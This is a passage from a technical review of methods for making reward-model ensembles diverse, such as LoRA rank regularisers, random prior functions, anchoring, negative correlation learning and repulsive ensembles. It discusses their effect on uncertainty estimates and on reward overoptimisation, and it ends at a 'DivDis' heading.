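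The pretrained models may not need to come from different families. For their final system, Zhang and colleagues combined two reward models trained on the same data, one based on Qwen2-VL and the other on its successor, Qwen2.5-VL. On VL-Reward Bench, the two had accuracies of 78.5% and 82.2%, and their ensemble reached 84.4%, which is 4.1 points above their average. The gain for Qwen and InternVL was 3.5 points. An ensemble of two Qwen2.5-VL reward models with different seeds would show how much of the gain comes from changing the pretrained model, but Zhang and colleagues don't include one in these comparisons.

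#### When a weaker member helps

The usefulness of a weaker model depends on both its errors and their correlation with the others'. For normal errors with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Afrin and Shihab give the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

If two reward models have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 4, the plain mean of their outputs has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better model alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce it to 0.80. But if the correlation is 0.5, the best weight for the weaker model is zero. In general, the weaker model should get a positive weight only if the correlation is below the better model's error standard deviation divided by the weaker model's, which is 1/2 here.

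Good ensemble weights are hard to estimate in practice. Zhang and colleagues tried weighting their models by accuracy or by average margin on 1,000 validation pairs, and both methods did worse than an unweighted mean on the multimodal and text averages. The validation pairs came from the same seven datasets as the training data, so they gave little information about how well each model would judge unfamiliar responses.

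Models from different families may also have different score scales. If one model scores a response 1 point above an alternative and another scores it 3 points below, the mean ranks the response lower, even if 3 points is a small difference on the second model's scale. Afrin and Shihab therefore subtract each model's average score and divide by a scale factor, both estimated on separate calibration data.

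All of these *BaseReward* ensemble results are accuracies on fixed pairs. They don't show whether the ensemble would be harder for a policy to exploit.

### Correlated errors across developers

Models from different developers can still make correlated errors, even though they can differ in architecture, pretraining text and finetuning all at once. Afrin and Shihab cite Kim and colleagues (2025) and Goel and colleagues (2025), who documented correlated failures across large model families, and Kohli (2026), who measured the effective number of votes in panels of AI judges. Kohli's measure is the counterpart of the effective-size formula for judges that cast discrete votes. When Afrin and Shihab audited five reward models from three families, an ensemble of four of them was equivalent to only about one and a half independent models.

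Correlated errors don't necessarily mean that models have learned the same flaws. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Nine judges each have an accuracy of 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, and their mistakes are independent within each group. Over the whole test, each judge has an accuracy of 70%, so a single mistake indicator has a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The error rate is 20 percentage points above its average on hard questions and 20 below on easy ones, which gives a covariance of $0.2^2 = 0.04$ between two judges' mistakes. Their correlation is

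$$\rho = \frac{0.04}{0.21} \approx 0.19$$

In this example, the nine judges have an effective size of about 3.6 under the formula. They share only a set of hard questions, with no data, architecture or training method in common.

The correlation still matters to anyone who combines the votes. The majority is right on almost all the easy questions but only half of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 75%, and adding more judges of the same kind won't raise it. The remedy depends on why the hard questions are hard, which can't be determined from the votes alone. If the cause is that all nine developers used similar training data, a judge trained on different data could help. If the questions are beyond current models, the panel needs a stronger judge.

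Wrong reference answers are another possible cause, because every judge that gives the right answer then appears to make the same mistake. Shared methods are even harder to isolate. Two developers may use the same preference dataset, train on text generated by the same language model, or copy each other's published recipes.

When two judges both get a multiple-choice question with three wrong options wrong, they will choose the same option a third of the time if they pick independently and evenly among the three. A higher rate suggests that their errors have a common cause, although one tempting wrong option could also produce it. Preference pairs don't allow this extra check because each pair has only one wrong answer.

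To find out which difference lowers the correlation between reward models, an experiment has to change one factor at a time. Christian and colleagues changed the pretrained model while keeping the preference data the same, and Eisenstein and colleagues varied pretraining and finetuning seeds separately. Finished models from two developers differ in many ways, so even a low correlation between them wouldn't show which difference was responsible.

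Afrin and Shihab also cite a result by Chen (2026) that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two. If their mistakes are fully independent, all three fail on 12.5% of questions. But if the number of mistaken judges is always one or three, with all four possible patterns equally common, all three fail on 25%. If the number is always zero or two, they never all fail. An ensemble that uses the minimum score relies on at least one member to reject a bad response, so with the same pairwise correlations it could miss twice as many bad responses as independence would suggest, or none.

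## Keeping members apart through their weights and random priors

Developers can also make members differ when they all share the same pretrained model, preference pairs and training settings. They can add a term to the objective that rewards differences between the members' weights. Or they can give each member its own random function, or keep it close to its own random starting weights, so that members disagree where the data don't determine the score. These methods take much less compute than separate pretraining, but different weights don't guarantee different scores, and a random function adds disagreement without adding information about what people prefer.

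### Rewarding different LoRA matrices

Zhai and colleagues designed a regulariser for LoRA ensembles, first posted around New Year 2024. For each adapted layer, they stack the members' $A$ matrices vertically. With $J$ members of rank $r$ and a layer with $d$ inputs, the stack $\mathbf{A}$ has $Jr$ rows and $d$ columns. Its rank is $r$ if all members have the same $A$, and $Jr$ if all the rows are linearly independent.

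Maximising a rank directly is computationally intractable, so they use the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values $s_i$, as a substitute. They divide it by the Frobenius norm:

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{A}\|_*}{\|\mathbf{A}\|_F} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

Without the division, training could increase the term simply by making all the weights larger.

If two members have rank one, each $A$ matrix is a single row. If both rows are (1, 0), the stack has singular values of $\sqrt2$ and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1, and the ratio is $2/\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, the highest possible for two rows.

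With $m_j$ for member $j$'s margin on a training pair, the full objective is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{J}\sum_j m_j\Big) + \lambda\,\frac{\|\mathbf{A}\|_*}{\|\mathbf{A}\|_F}$$

with the ratio averaged over the adapted layers. The paper calls this a loss function, but training has to maximise it. Anyone who minimised it as printed would get a reward model that prefers the rejected responses and whose members are as alike as possible.

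The ranking term contains only the mean margin, so an individual member doesn't have to rank a pair correctly. Margins of 5 and −3 have the same mean as margins of 1 and 1, and both give a loss of 0.31, although the average member loss is 1.53 in the first case. Fitting the mean therefore carries the hazards of joint training, in which members can differ on the training data in ways that don't help on new data.

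### Orthogonal weights, equal scores

The regulariser compares weights, but members with different weights can still give the same scores, and an ensemble needs different ones. For example, the orthogonal rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1 on the input (1, 1), so two members with these rows and the same $B$ make the same correction to the pretrained layer. On (1, −1) the rows give 1 and −1, so how much the members differ depends on the input. If a layer's inputs mostly lie near the direction (1, 1), the two members compute nearly the same function despite having the highest possible ratio.

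Conversely, two members with the same row (1, 0) have the lowest possible ratio, but their corrections are exactly opposite if one has $B = 1$ and the other $B = -1$. Multiplying a member's $A$ by a constant and dividing its $B$ by the same constant changes no score, but it can change the ratio. For the orthogonal rows, multiplying the first member's $A$ by 10 lowers the ratio from 1.41 to 1.09.

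At higher ranks, the ratio also doesn't separate differences between members from differences within them. Suppose two members of rank two both have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their $A$ matrices are identical. Now suppose instead that one member has the row (1, 0) twice and the other has (0, 1) twice, so their $A$ matrices have nothing in common. Both stacks contain the same four rows in a different order, so both have a ratio of 1.41. A penalty on only the overlap between members, such as the squared entries of $A_1A_2^\top$, would differ between the two cases, but it would still measure weights rather than scores.

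The regulariser's effects may be small because random rows in a space of many dimensions are almost orthogonal to begin with. For five members of rank 8 in a layer with 4,096 inputs, the highest possible ratio is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.32$, and independent normal starting weights already reach about 99.9% of it. The first training steps barely change $A$, because $B$ starts at zero. The regulariser therefore has almost nothing to improve at the start, and later it can do little except stop the rows from becoming more alike or more unequal in size. The ordinary LoRA ensembles that Zhai and colleagues found too homogeneous presumably started near the maximum ratio too, so a lack of orthogonality was probably not the main reason they were homogeneous.

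### Small gains from the nuclear norm

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with ensembles of five. For summaries of Reddit posts, they built the members on OPT, a language model with about 350 million parameters, and used labels from a gold reward model. For chatbot answers, they built the members on Llama2-7B and used human preferences. In the table, the first row for each model shows a single, fully finetuned reward model.

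| Pretrained model | Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Single model | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| OPT | LoRA ensemble | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| OPT | LoRA ensemble with regulariser | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Llama2-7B | Single model | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| Llama2-7B | LoRA ensemble | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| Llama2-7B | LoRA ensemble with regulariser | 0.720 | 0.485 |

With Llama2-7B, the ordinary LoRA ensemble gained 2.5 percentage points over the single model, and the regulariser added one more. With OPT, the regulariser changed nothing. The results have no error bars, so the one-point gain could be noise.

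The calibration errors near 0.5 probably reflect an unusual calculation. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. At an accuracy of 70%, a reward model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would normally have a calibration error of about 0.2, and one that was always 99% confident would have about 0.29. Zhai and colleagues rescaled the margins so that the largest one in the test set meant 99% confidence, which lets a single extreme pair set the scale for all the others. The calibration errors in *RewardUQ* are below 0.1 for every type of reward model tested.

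During reinforcement learning, the ordinary LoRA ensemble's uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation of its members' scores, rose steeply until the policy reached a KL divergence of about 50 from its starting point. Between 50 and 100, it was little help in telling good responses from those of overoptimised policies. With the regulariser, uncertainty rose more steadily over the whole range, which makes it a more useful warning of overoptimisation. But a separate policy was trained against each ensemble, so the difference may come from what the two policies learned to write.

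Better uncertainty estimates don't prevent overoptimisation unless they are used in training. When the policy maximised the regularised ensemble's mean score, it still overoptimised significantly. In the summarisation task, over four seeds, overoptimisation disappeared only when Zhai and colleagues subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the reward. With the penalty, the reward model's own score was lower and the gold score was higher.

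They did not run the same penalty with an ordinary LoRA ensemble, so the improvement could come entirely from the penalty. Their main comparison, in which the complete method clearly beats standard training, has the same weakness because its baseline is a single reward model with full finetuning. They also note that computing singular values slows training and that the penalty can over-penalise good responses that differ only slightly from familiar ones.

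### Random prior functions

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer took a different approach in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each member $k$ consists of a trainable network $g_k$ and a second network $f_k$ with random weights that never change:

$$r_k(x,y) = g_k(x,y) + \lambda f_k(x,y)$$

Training can adjust only $g_k$, which learns to cancel the random function's errors where there are preference data. Where there are no data and nothing learned elsewhere carries over, the random function remains, and it differs between members.

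In the earlier linear example, the features were accuracy, length and a third feature that didn't vary in the data. The single training pair had a feature difference of (1, 1, 0) and a target margin of 2. Suppose two members' trainable weights start at zero, and the first member also has fixed random weights of (0.5, −0.5, 1) while the second has (−1, 0, −1). Training adds 1 × (1, 1, 0) to the first and 1.5 × (1, 1, 0) to the second, so their total weights become (1.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1.5, −1).

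| Feature difference | Margins from the random functions | Margins after training |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), the training pair | 0 and −1 | 2 and 2 |
| (0, 1, 0), length alone | −0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1), the third feature | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |

The members now agree on the training pair but disagree about length. Their disagreement is useful because the data cannot show whether people preferred the response for its accuracy or its length. Without the random functions, the members had almost the same length weight.

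The disagreement helps only if the ensemble's combined score takes it into account. Suppose each random weight is independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Over many members, the length weight then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the mean score overrates long responses as much as before. A response that is 10 units longer has a mean margin of 10, with a standard deviation of 7.1. Subtracting one standard deviation reduces the margin to 2.9, and subtracting two makes it negative. Random priors should therefore help more when the ensemble takes the minimum score or penalises disagreement than when it takes the mean.

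Random priors also don't help with biased labels. If we add a second training pair whose responses differ only in length, and people preferred the longer one with a target margin of 1, every member ends up with a length weight of exactly 1, whatever its random function. The members no longer disagree because the data now determine the length weight, even though that weight reflects the labellers' bias.

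The strength $\lambda$ matters a great deal, because halving the random weights halves the standard deviation for length. The developer can't determine the right value from the training labels, so choosing one means assuming how much the true reward might vary in directions that the data don't cover. An added random function is also an imperfect replacement for random initial weights. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald's function-noise ensembles, which had essentially this design, were much less accurate than ensembles with ordinary random starts.

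### Anchoring to random starting weights

Anchoring adds a penalty, $\zeta\|\theta_k - \theta_{k,0}\|^2$, on each member's distance from its own random starting weights, and needs no second network. This pulls members towards different points, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them all towards zero, and so towards each other.

The linear example shows what this changes. Suppose the training pair occurs $n$ times, and a member's starting margin on it is $f_0$. With squared loss and a penalty of strength $\zeta$ (with a factor of ½ on both terms), the member's final margin is

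$$\frac{4n + \zeta f_0}{2n + \zeta}$$

With $\zeta = 2$, half of any difference between the members' starting margins remains after training on a single copy of the pair, and 9% remains after training on ten copies. Without the penalty, training would remove the difference completely, even if the only evidence were one noisy label. In directions that the data don't cover, the penalty has no effect on a linear model, but in a nonlinear network it also keeps the weights closer to where they started.

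According to the theory described by He and colleagues, an anchored member of an ensemble of linear models with normal noise is an exact random sample from the Bayesian posterior if it also trains on labels with its own added noise. If the noise variance is twice the prior variance of each weight, which corresponds to $\zeta = 2$, Bayes' rule leaves half of the prior variance on the training pair after one observation. Anchoring without the added label noise leaves only a quarter, so the members look more certain than they should. The anchored reward models in *RewardUQ* use the penalty but no added label noise.

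*RewardUQ* applies the same penalty to ensembles of small scoring networks and to LoRA ensembles, but the penalty affects them differently. A scoring network's starting weights define a random function, so keeping each network close to its own starting weights preserves variety. In a LoRA ensemble, the penalty anchors each member's $B$ at zero, which pulls every member towards the same pretrained model. It preserves variety only in the scoring layers and in the random $A$ matrices, which have no effect while $B$ is zero.

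### Adding the randomness that a wide network lacks

He et al. worked out which random function to add to each member of an ensemble of very wide networks trained from scratch. In the kernel solution for lazy training, the trained members differ only in what remains of their starting functions. For the ensemble to match a Bayesian posterior, the covariance of these starting functions has to be proportional to the kernel $K$. It isn't, because it equals only the last layer's contribution to $K$, which includes contributions from every layer.

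Their remedy is to add the missing part. For each member, they draw a second set of random weights, set the final layer's weights in it to zero, and call the result $\theta^*$. The fixed function they add is

$$\delta(x) = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\theta^*$$

Its covariance is the contribution of all the layers before the last, so the starting function plus $\delta$ has covariance $K$. At infinite width and under squared loss, each trained member is then an exact sample from a Bayesian posterior whose variance is

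$$K(x,x) - K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x)$$

With one training pair $X$ and a kernel scaled so that $K(x,x) = 1$ everywhere, the variance at a new pair $x$ is $1 - K(x,X)^2$. The variance is 0.19 when the kernel value between the two pairs is 0.9, 0.75 when it is 0.5, and 1 when the pairs are unrelated. He et al. prove that the modified ensembles are more conservative than ordinary ones in the infinite-width limit. In their experiments with finite networks, the modified ensembles could also outperform ordinary ones on data unlike the training set, in both regression and classification. The modification adds negligible computation per member.

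One could add the same function to the members of a finetune ensemble, where ordinary training has very little randomness. The guarantee wouldn't carry over, because the hidden layers come from pretraining instead of a random draw. A practical problem is that the gradients of the hidden layers are proportional to the weights of the new scoring layer, so $\delta$ is small when those weights are small.

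### Anchored heads that choose what to label

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses anchoring to help collect preference data. Thirty open language models answer each prompt, and an ensemble of small scoring networks, or heads, estimates each answer's reward and its uncertainty. The method uses these estimates to choose which two answers a judge should compare. All the heads sit on one frozen reward model with 4 billion parameters. The anchor starts at a strength of 1.0 and decays exponentially as data accumulate, because the heads are most likely to collapse onto one solution early on, when the gradients are large. The loss also includes the term that centres scores around zero.

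To test the data, Melikidze and colleagues trained a new reward model on the chosen pairs and separately finetuned a policy on them. The table shows gains over the starting model on RewardBench 2, which tests reward models, and in the average score on four policy tests.

| How the pair is chosen | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.297 | 0.016 |
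| Sampled best and sampled worst answer | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Largest gap under optimistic estimates | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 answers | 0.318 | 0.111 |

The second row depends most directly on disagreement, and its results are disappointing. Choosing the most uncertain comparison improved the reward model by 0.019 over random choice, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant, and produced a worse policy. The successful rules are designed to pick answers with a large gap in quality. The rule in the last row has the same aim and needs no ensemble, but it requires every answer to be judged. The ensemble's quality estimates remove the need for most of that judging, but this doesn't show that its uncertainty is accurate.

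The gains for reward models are also less reliable than they appear in the table. When the researchers repeated the two ensemble-based gap rules with five seeds, the average gains on RewardBench 2 were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single result for random choice. Those runs may have used different settings. The policy gains held up much better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

These comparisons all vary the rule for choosing pairs and keep the anchor's initial strength at 1.0, so they don't show whether anchoring made the heads' disagreement more useful.

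### Twenty heads with random priors

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of random priors. Its method, BayesianPRM, scores each step of a solution by the probability that continuing from there leads to a correct answer. The labels are success rates over 16 attempts rather than human preferences, so the labellers' biases discussed above do not affect them.

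The design has 20 heads on one language model with 8 billion parameters. Each head has its own fixed random network, whose output is multiplied by 10 and added to the head's output before a sigmoid turns the sum into a probability. The heads and a small weighting network add only 0.48% to the number of parameters. Qiao and colleagues took the pairing of heads with random networks from *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024). That paper's method uses a few labels collected for a new task to give more weight to the members that predict them best, which helps only if the members differ.

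BayesianPRM reweights its heads for every step it scores. A small network first estimates which heads are reliable. BayesianPRM then multiplies each head's weight by $e^{-r/0.05}$, where $r$ is that head's predicted probability. If two equally reliable heads predict 0.9 and 0.7, the head predicting 0.7 gets about 55 times the weight of the other, and the combined score is 0.704. This is close to taking the minimum among the reliable heads. The adjustment has no effect when all the heads predict the same probability.

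On four benchmarks of reasoning about images, the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions. The average accuracy was 55.0% for an ordinary reward model, 55.4% for the plain mean of the heads, and 56.5% for the full method. They also varied the strength of the random priors:

| Strength of the random priors | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 55.2% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 56.1% |

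Increasing the strength of the priors from 0.1 to 10 improved accuracy on all four benchmarks. With the weakest priors, the full method did no better than the plain mean of the heads at the standard setting, which fits the idea that reweighting helps only when the heads disagree to some extent.

This is the most direct evidence that random priors help a reward model, but it only partly isolates their effect, since the lowest strength tested was 0.1 rather than zero. Qiao and colleagues did not measure how much the heads disagreed, so a link between stronger priors and more diversity is plausible but untested. They also chose the strength of 10 from these same benchmark results. With three training seeds, the standard deviations on single benchmarks were about 0.4 to 1.1 points, not much smaller than the gains.

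The theory also applies only loosely to this design. The random networks have fixed weights, but their input is the hidden state of a language model that trains along with the heads, so the random functions of the text change during training. Training can also reduce the heads' disagreement by changing the hidden states instead of correcting each head. Adding more heads barely raised accuracy, which was 56.1% with 10 heads, 56.5% with 20, and 56.6% with 100.

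### What a shared representation hides

If a shared model gives two responses the same hidden state $h$, no head on it can rank one above the other, even with anchoring or random priors. Each head computes its score from $h$, and the random function also takes $h$ as its input, so each head gives both responses the same score. That score may still differ between heads.

Suppose two answers differ only in the distance they give between Seattle and its airport, and the shared model represents them almost identically. A thousand heads on that model would be no better than one at choosing the correct distance. If the hidden state also looks like those of good answers in the training data, the heads will agree on a high score for both, and a penalty for disagreement won't lower it. LoRA members can in principle avoid this problem, because each has its own corrections to the hidden layers and could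 learn to represent the distance, but a larger nuclear norm doesn't make any of them learn it.

*RewardUQ* compares methods and shows how much the shared representation matters. It ranks reward models by a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. No method was consistently best. Anchored heads on frozen hidden states did worse than LoRA ensembles, which adapt the hidden layers, when both started from Qwen 3, a general-purpose language model. The heads on frozen states improved a lot when they used Skywork-Reward-V2, a version of Qwen 3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Because the comparison is between whole methods, it doesn't show what anchoring contributed.

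On a frozen representation, an ensemble may not even be necessary. In most settings, the best method in *RewardUQ* was a single linear head with an uncertainty of

$$u(h) = \sqrt{h^\top H^{-1} h}, \qquad H = \sum_i h_i h_i^\top + \lambda I$$

where $h_i$ is the difference between the hidden states of the two responses in training pair $i$. For the linear example with $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives 0.82 for the training pair's feature difference (1, 1, 0) and 1.41 for (1, −1, 0), a difference of the same size that the data don't cover. Under squared loss, an unlimited number of anchored linear heads with added label noise would have this same standard deviation, up to a constant factor. The formula gives it directly, without the sampling error of a small ensemble.

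Starting from an existing reward model makes the heads more accurate, but they all share that model's representation of quality, including any omissions it learned from its 26 million preference pairs. *RewardUQ* tested accuracy and calibration on fixed pairs and did not train policies, so its results can't show whether a policy would exploit those omissions.

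## Training members to disagree in their predictions

Members with different weights or different random priors may still agree on the responses that a policy learns to exploit. A more direct approach is to compare the members' predictions during training and reward differences between them. The results depend largely on which inputs the objective uses. Members can usually disagree on labelled pairs only by fitting the labels less well, a problem that unlabelled responses avoid, but without labels there is no way to check whether the disagreement is reasonable.

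### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao introduced negative correlation learning in 1999. In a common form of the method, member $j$ minimises its squared error plus a penalty for deviating in the same direction as the other members:

$$(f_j - t)^2 + \lambda\,(f_j - \bar f)\sum_{k\neq j}(f_k - \bar f)$$

The members' deviations from the mean prediction $\bar f$ sum to zero, so the deviations of all members except $j$ sum to $-(f_j - \bar f)$. The penalty is therefore $-\lambda(f_j-\bar f)^2$, which rewards each member for its squared distance from the mean. Averaged over the members, the objective is the mean member loss minus $\lambda$ times the spread, as in the ambiguity decomposition.

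For reward models, the same idea with log loss and margins gives

$$\frac1J\sum_j \ell(m_j) - \lambda\cdot\text{spread} \;=\; (1-\lambda)\,\frac1J\sum_j \ell(m_j) + \lambda\,\ell(\bar m)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the members train separately. At $\lambda = 1$ their individual losses drop out and only the loss of the mean margin remains, which is called joint training. (The ranking term in Zhai and colleagues' LoRA objective is of this kind.)

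Negative correlation learning pushes members' predictions apart on the labelled training inputs. Liu and Yao's paper long predates language reward models. The evidence on the objective below comes from regression, image classification and text prediction.

### Learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training gave worse ensembles than separate training for all eight image-classification architectures they tried on ImageNet, even though joint training optimises the ensemble's loss, which is what developers care about. An ensemble of five separately trained ResNet-18 networks had an accuracy of 68.1%, against 62.7% for five trained jointly. With five SqueezeNets, the accuracies were 56.3% for separate training and 42.7% for joint training.

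They attribute this to learner collusion, in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the mean. Suppose two reward models each have a margin of 1 on a preference pair. The table shows what happens when one margin rises and the other falls by the same amount.

| Margins | Mean margin | Combined loss | Mean member loss | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
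| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 3 and −1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.681 | 0.368 |
| 11 and −9 | 1 | 0.313 | 4.500 | 4.187 |

The ensemble's prediction is the same in every row, but in the last two rows one member prefers the wrong response. The extra spread contains no new information about the pair.

The value of $\lambda$ determines whether training discourages these shifts. With $\lambda = 0.5$, moving from margins of 1 and 1 to margins of 3 and −1 raises the objective from 0.313 to 0.497, so training discourages the move. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective is 0.313 in every row, so nothing stops the members from drifting apart. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the objective falls to 0.129 in the second row and −1.780 in the third, so training pushes the members apart indefinitely. Jeffares and colleagues prove that when $\lambda > 1$, the objective has no lower bound for practically any loss that can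 grow without limit.

The shifts cancel on the training pairs because training fits the mean there, but they may not cancel on a new pair. If one member's margin rises from 1 to 2 while the other's falls from 1 to −3, the mean margin is −0.5 and the ensemble picks the wrong response.

To check this explanation, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles on four regression datasets with values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and looked for three signs of collusion:

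- The spread on test data stayed fairly low for most values of $\lambda$, then shot up near 1, often far above the ensemble's own squared error.
- Near $\lambda = 1$, about half of the spread typically came from constant offsets. Subtracting each member's offset removed that half and left the ensemble's predictions unchanged.
- Randomly dropping some members at test time did serious damage near $\lambda = 1$ and had little effect elsewhere.

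Collusion typically appeared only as $\lambda$ approached 1, so a moderate penalty might avoid it. Jeffares and colleagues don't settle whether it would, and they still recommend separate training as the default.

### Why a penalty should act on margins

Adding a different constant to each member's scores for a prompt is an even easier way to make reward models look diverse. Suppose two members both score the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0. If we add 10 to both of the first member's scores and subtract 10 from both of the second's, the variance of each response's score rises from 0 to 100. Both margins are still 1, so neither member's loss changes, whereas collusion in the margins makes the individual members worse.

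The usual centring term, $\eta\,(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$, helps only if the regulariser is weak. When two members shift their scores by $c$ in opposite directions, their average centring penalty rises by $4\eta c^2$, or $0.04c^2$ with the usual $\eta = 0.01$, while the variance of their scores rises by $c^2$. A regulariser that rewards score variance with a weight above 0.04 therefore outweighs the centring term, and the shift grows without limit.

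The resulting variance is also useless as a warning, because it is the same for every response to the prompt. A diversity regulariser should compare the members' margins, because the constants cancel in them.

### Repulsion through a kernel

A reward for squared distance keeps growing as members move apart. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, use a push that fades with distance instead. Let $f_i$ be the list of member $i$'s outputs on a batch of inputs. The desired change in these outputs is

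$$\Delta f_i \propto \nabla_{f_i} \log p(f_i \mid \mathcal D) \;-\; \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{f_i} k(f_i,f_j)}{\sum_j k(f_i,f_j)}, \qquad k(f_i,f_j) = e^{-\|f_i-f_j\|^2/h}$$

The first term improves the fit to the data $\mathcal D$ and to a prior. The second pushes the member away from others with similar outputs. The network's gradients then convert this change in outputs into a change in weights.

With two members, one preference pair and $h = 1$, the push is about 0.10 when the margins differ by 0.1, 0.54 when they differ by 1, and 0.0007 when they differ by 3. Repulsion therefore does little to drive the members further apart once their margins differ widely. But the push is also zero when their outputs are identical, so repulsion needs some initial difference, and a finetune ensemble may start with very little.

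The total reward for moving apart is also limited. The second term is the gradient of the logarithm of $\frac1J\sum_j k(f_i,f_j)$, which can fall by at most $\log J$, or 1.6 for five members. The first term adds up the losses on all the training pairs, so with 50,000 pairs, raising the average loss by 0.0001 adds 5 to the total, more than three times the largest possible reward. Repulsion can therefore have little effect on predictions where the labels determine the answer, unless a developer increases its strength.

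This is deliberate. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that with infinitely many members the method converges to the Bayesian posterior, which narrows as data accumulate. The posterior represents the uncertainty that remains given the data, so if the labels are biased, it narrows around the biased answer.

Another version compares the members' weights. In a one-dimensional regression example, ordinary ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights showed too little uncertainty in the gap between clusters of data. Ensembles with repulsion between outputs came closer to the posterior found by a sampling method that needs much more computation. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists other variants, which compare the members' internal features or the gradients of their outputs with respect to the input.

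D'Angelo and Fortuin's method compares the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs, as negative correlation learning does. They tested it on synthetic and real prediction tasks, not on reward models.

### A test on language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested a diversity penalty directly, on small language models that predict text one byte at a time. They wanted to know whether a penalty could restore the diversity that late branching loses, so they again copied a model after 125 of its 200 bytes of training text per parameter. The original model, the parent, trained as usual. The copy minimised its own loss minus a reward for differing from the parent's current predictions on the training text:

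$$L(q_B) - 2\lambda\cdot\text{spread}, \qquad \text{spread} = -\,\mathbb E\,\log\sum_y \sqrt{q_P(y)\,q_B(y)}$$

Here $q_P(y)$ and $q_B(y)$ are the probabilities that the parent and the copy assign to the next byte $y$. If the two distributions are identical, the sum is 1 and the spread is 0. The factor of 2 makes $\lambda = 1$ correspond to joint training, except that the objective updates only the copy.

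The table shows the results for the smallest model, with 2.8 million parameters, in bits per byte of held-out text.

| Pair | Mean member loss | Spread | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without a penalty | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Copy with $\lambda = 0.25$ | 1.5432 | 0.0089 | 1.5342 |
| Copy with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Copy with $\lambda = 1$ | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
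| Two separate runs without a penalty | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The best setting, $\lambda = 0.5$, raised the spread by almost half but closed only about 4% of the gap in combined loss between the late-branching pair and two separate runs. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty produced two-thirds as much spread as separate runs but almost none of their reduction in combined loss.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then repeated the $\lambda = 1$ test with models of up to 51 million parameters. Across four sizes, the penalty multiplied the spread by 2.30 to 2.72, but higher member loss offset 93% to 106% of the added spread. The net effect ranged from 0.0008 bits per byte better to 0.0006 worse. When they averaged the members' probabilities instead of their log probabilities, the penalty made the ensemble worse at every size, and they call the penalty pointless.

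That conclusion rests mainly on the results at the strongest penalty, where collusion is also most likely. At the two weaker settings, higher member loss offset only about 73% of the added spread, though the remaining gain was still tiny. The exact net effects aren't reliable, because there was only one parent and one copy per size, and repeat runs of the parent differed by up to 0.0003 bits per byte. The parent's training also didn't depend on the copy, so the two could not shift in opposite directions together. Full collusion therefore can't explain the higher loss here, and the copy became a worse predictor as it moved away from its parent.

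### Disagreement on unfamiliar responses

A supporter of diversity penalties could reply that average loss on familiar text was the wrong thing to measure in this test, because a reward-model ensemble needs to give a warning when the policy produces text unlike the training data.

The linear example gives this reply some support. The training pair had a feature difference of (1, 1, 0) and a target margin of 2, so accuracy and length explained the preference equally well. An ensemble whose members have weights of (1, 1, 0) and (1.1, 0.9, 0.2) fits the pair with zero loss. So does an ensemble with weights of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), in which the first member rewards only accuracy and the second only length. No test on similar pairs could distinguish the two ensembles.

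The two ensembles differ on a response that is 10 units longer and otherwise equal. For the similar members, the mean margin minus one standard deviation is 9, as before. The specialised members give margins of 0 and 20, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, so the same calculation gives 0. Diversity doesn't change the mean score, but it removes the incentive to write longer responses for a policy that is penalised for disagreement.

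However, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' result also counts against using disagreement as a warning. Their penalty created disagreement on ordinary text by making a member worse at predicting it. The equivalent in a reward-model ensemble would be false alarms about ordinary good responses, and an uncertainty penalty would push the policy away from those responses. The reply works only if the extra disagreement appears on unfamiliar responses and not on familiar ones.

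#### DivDis

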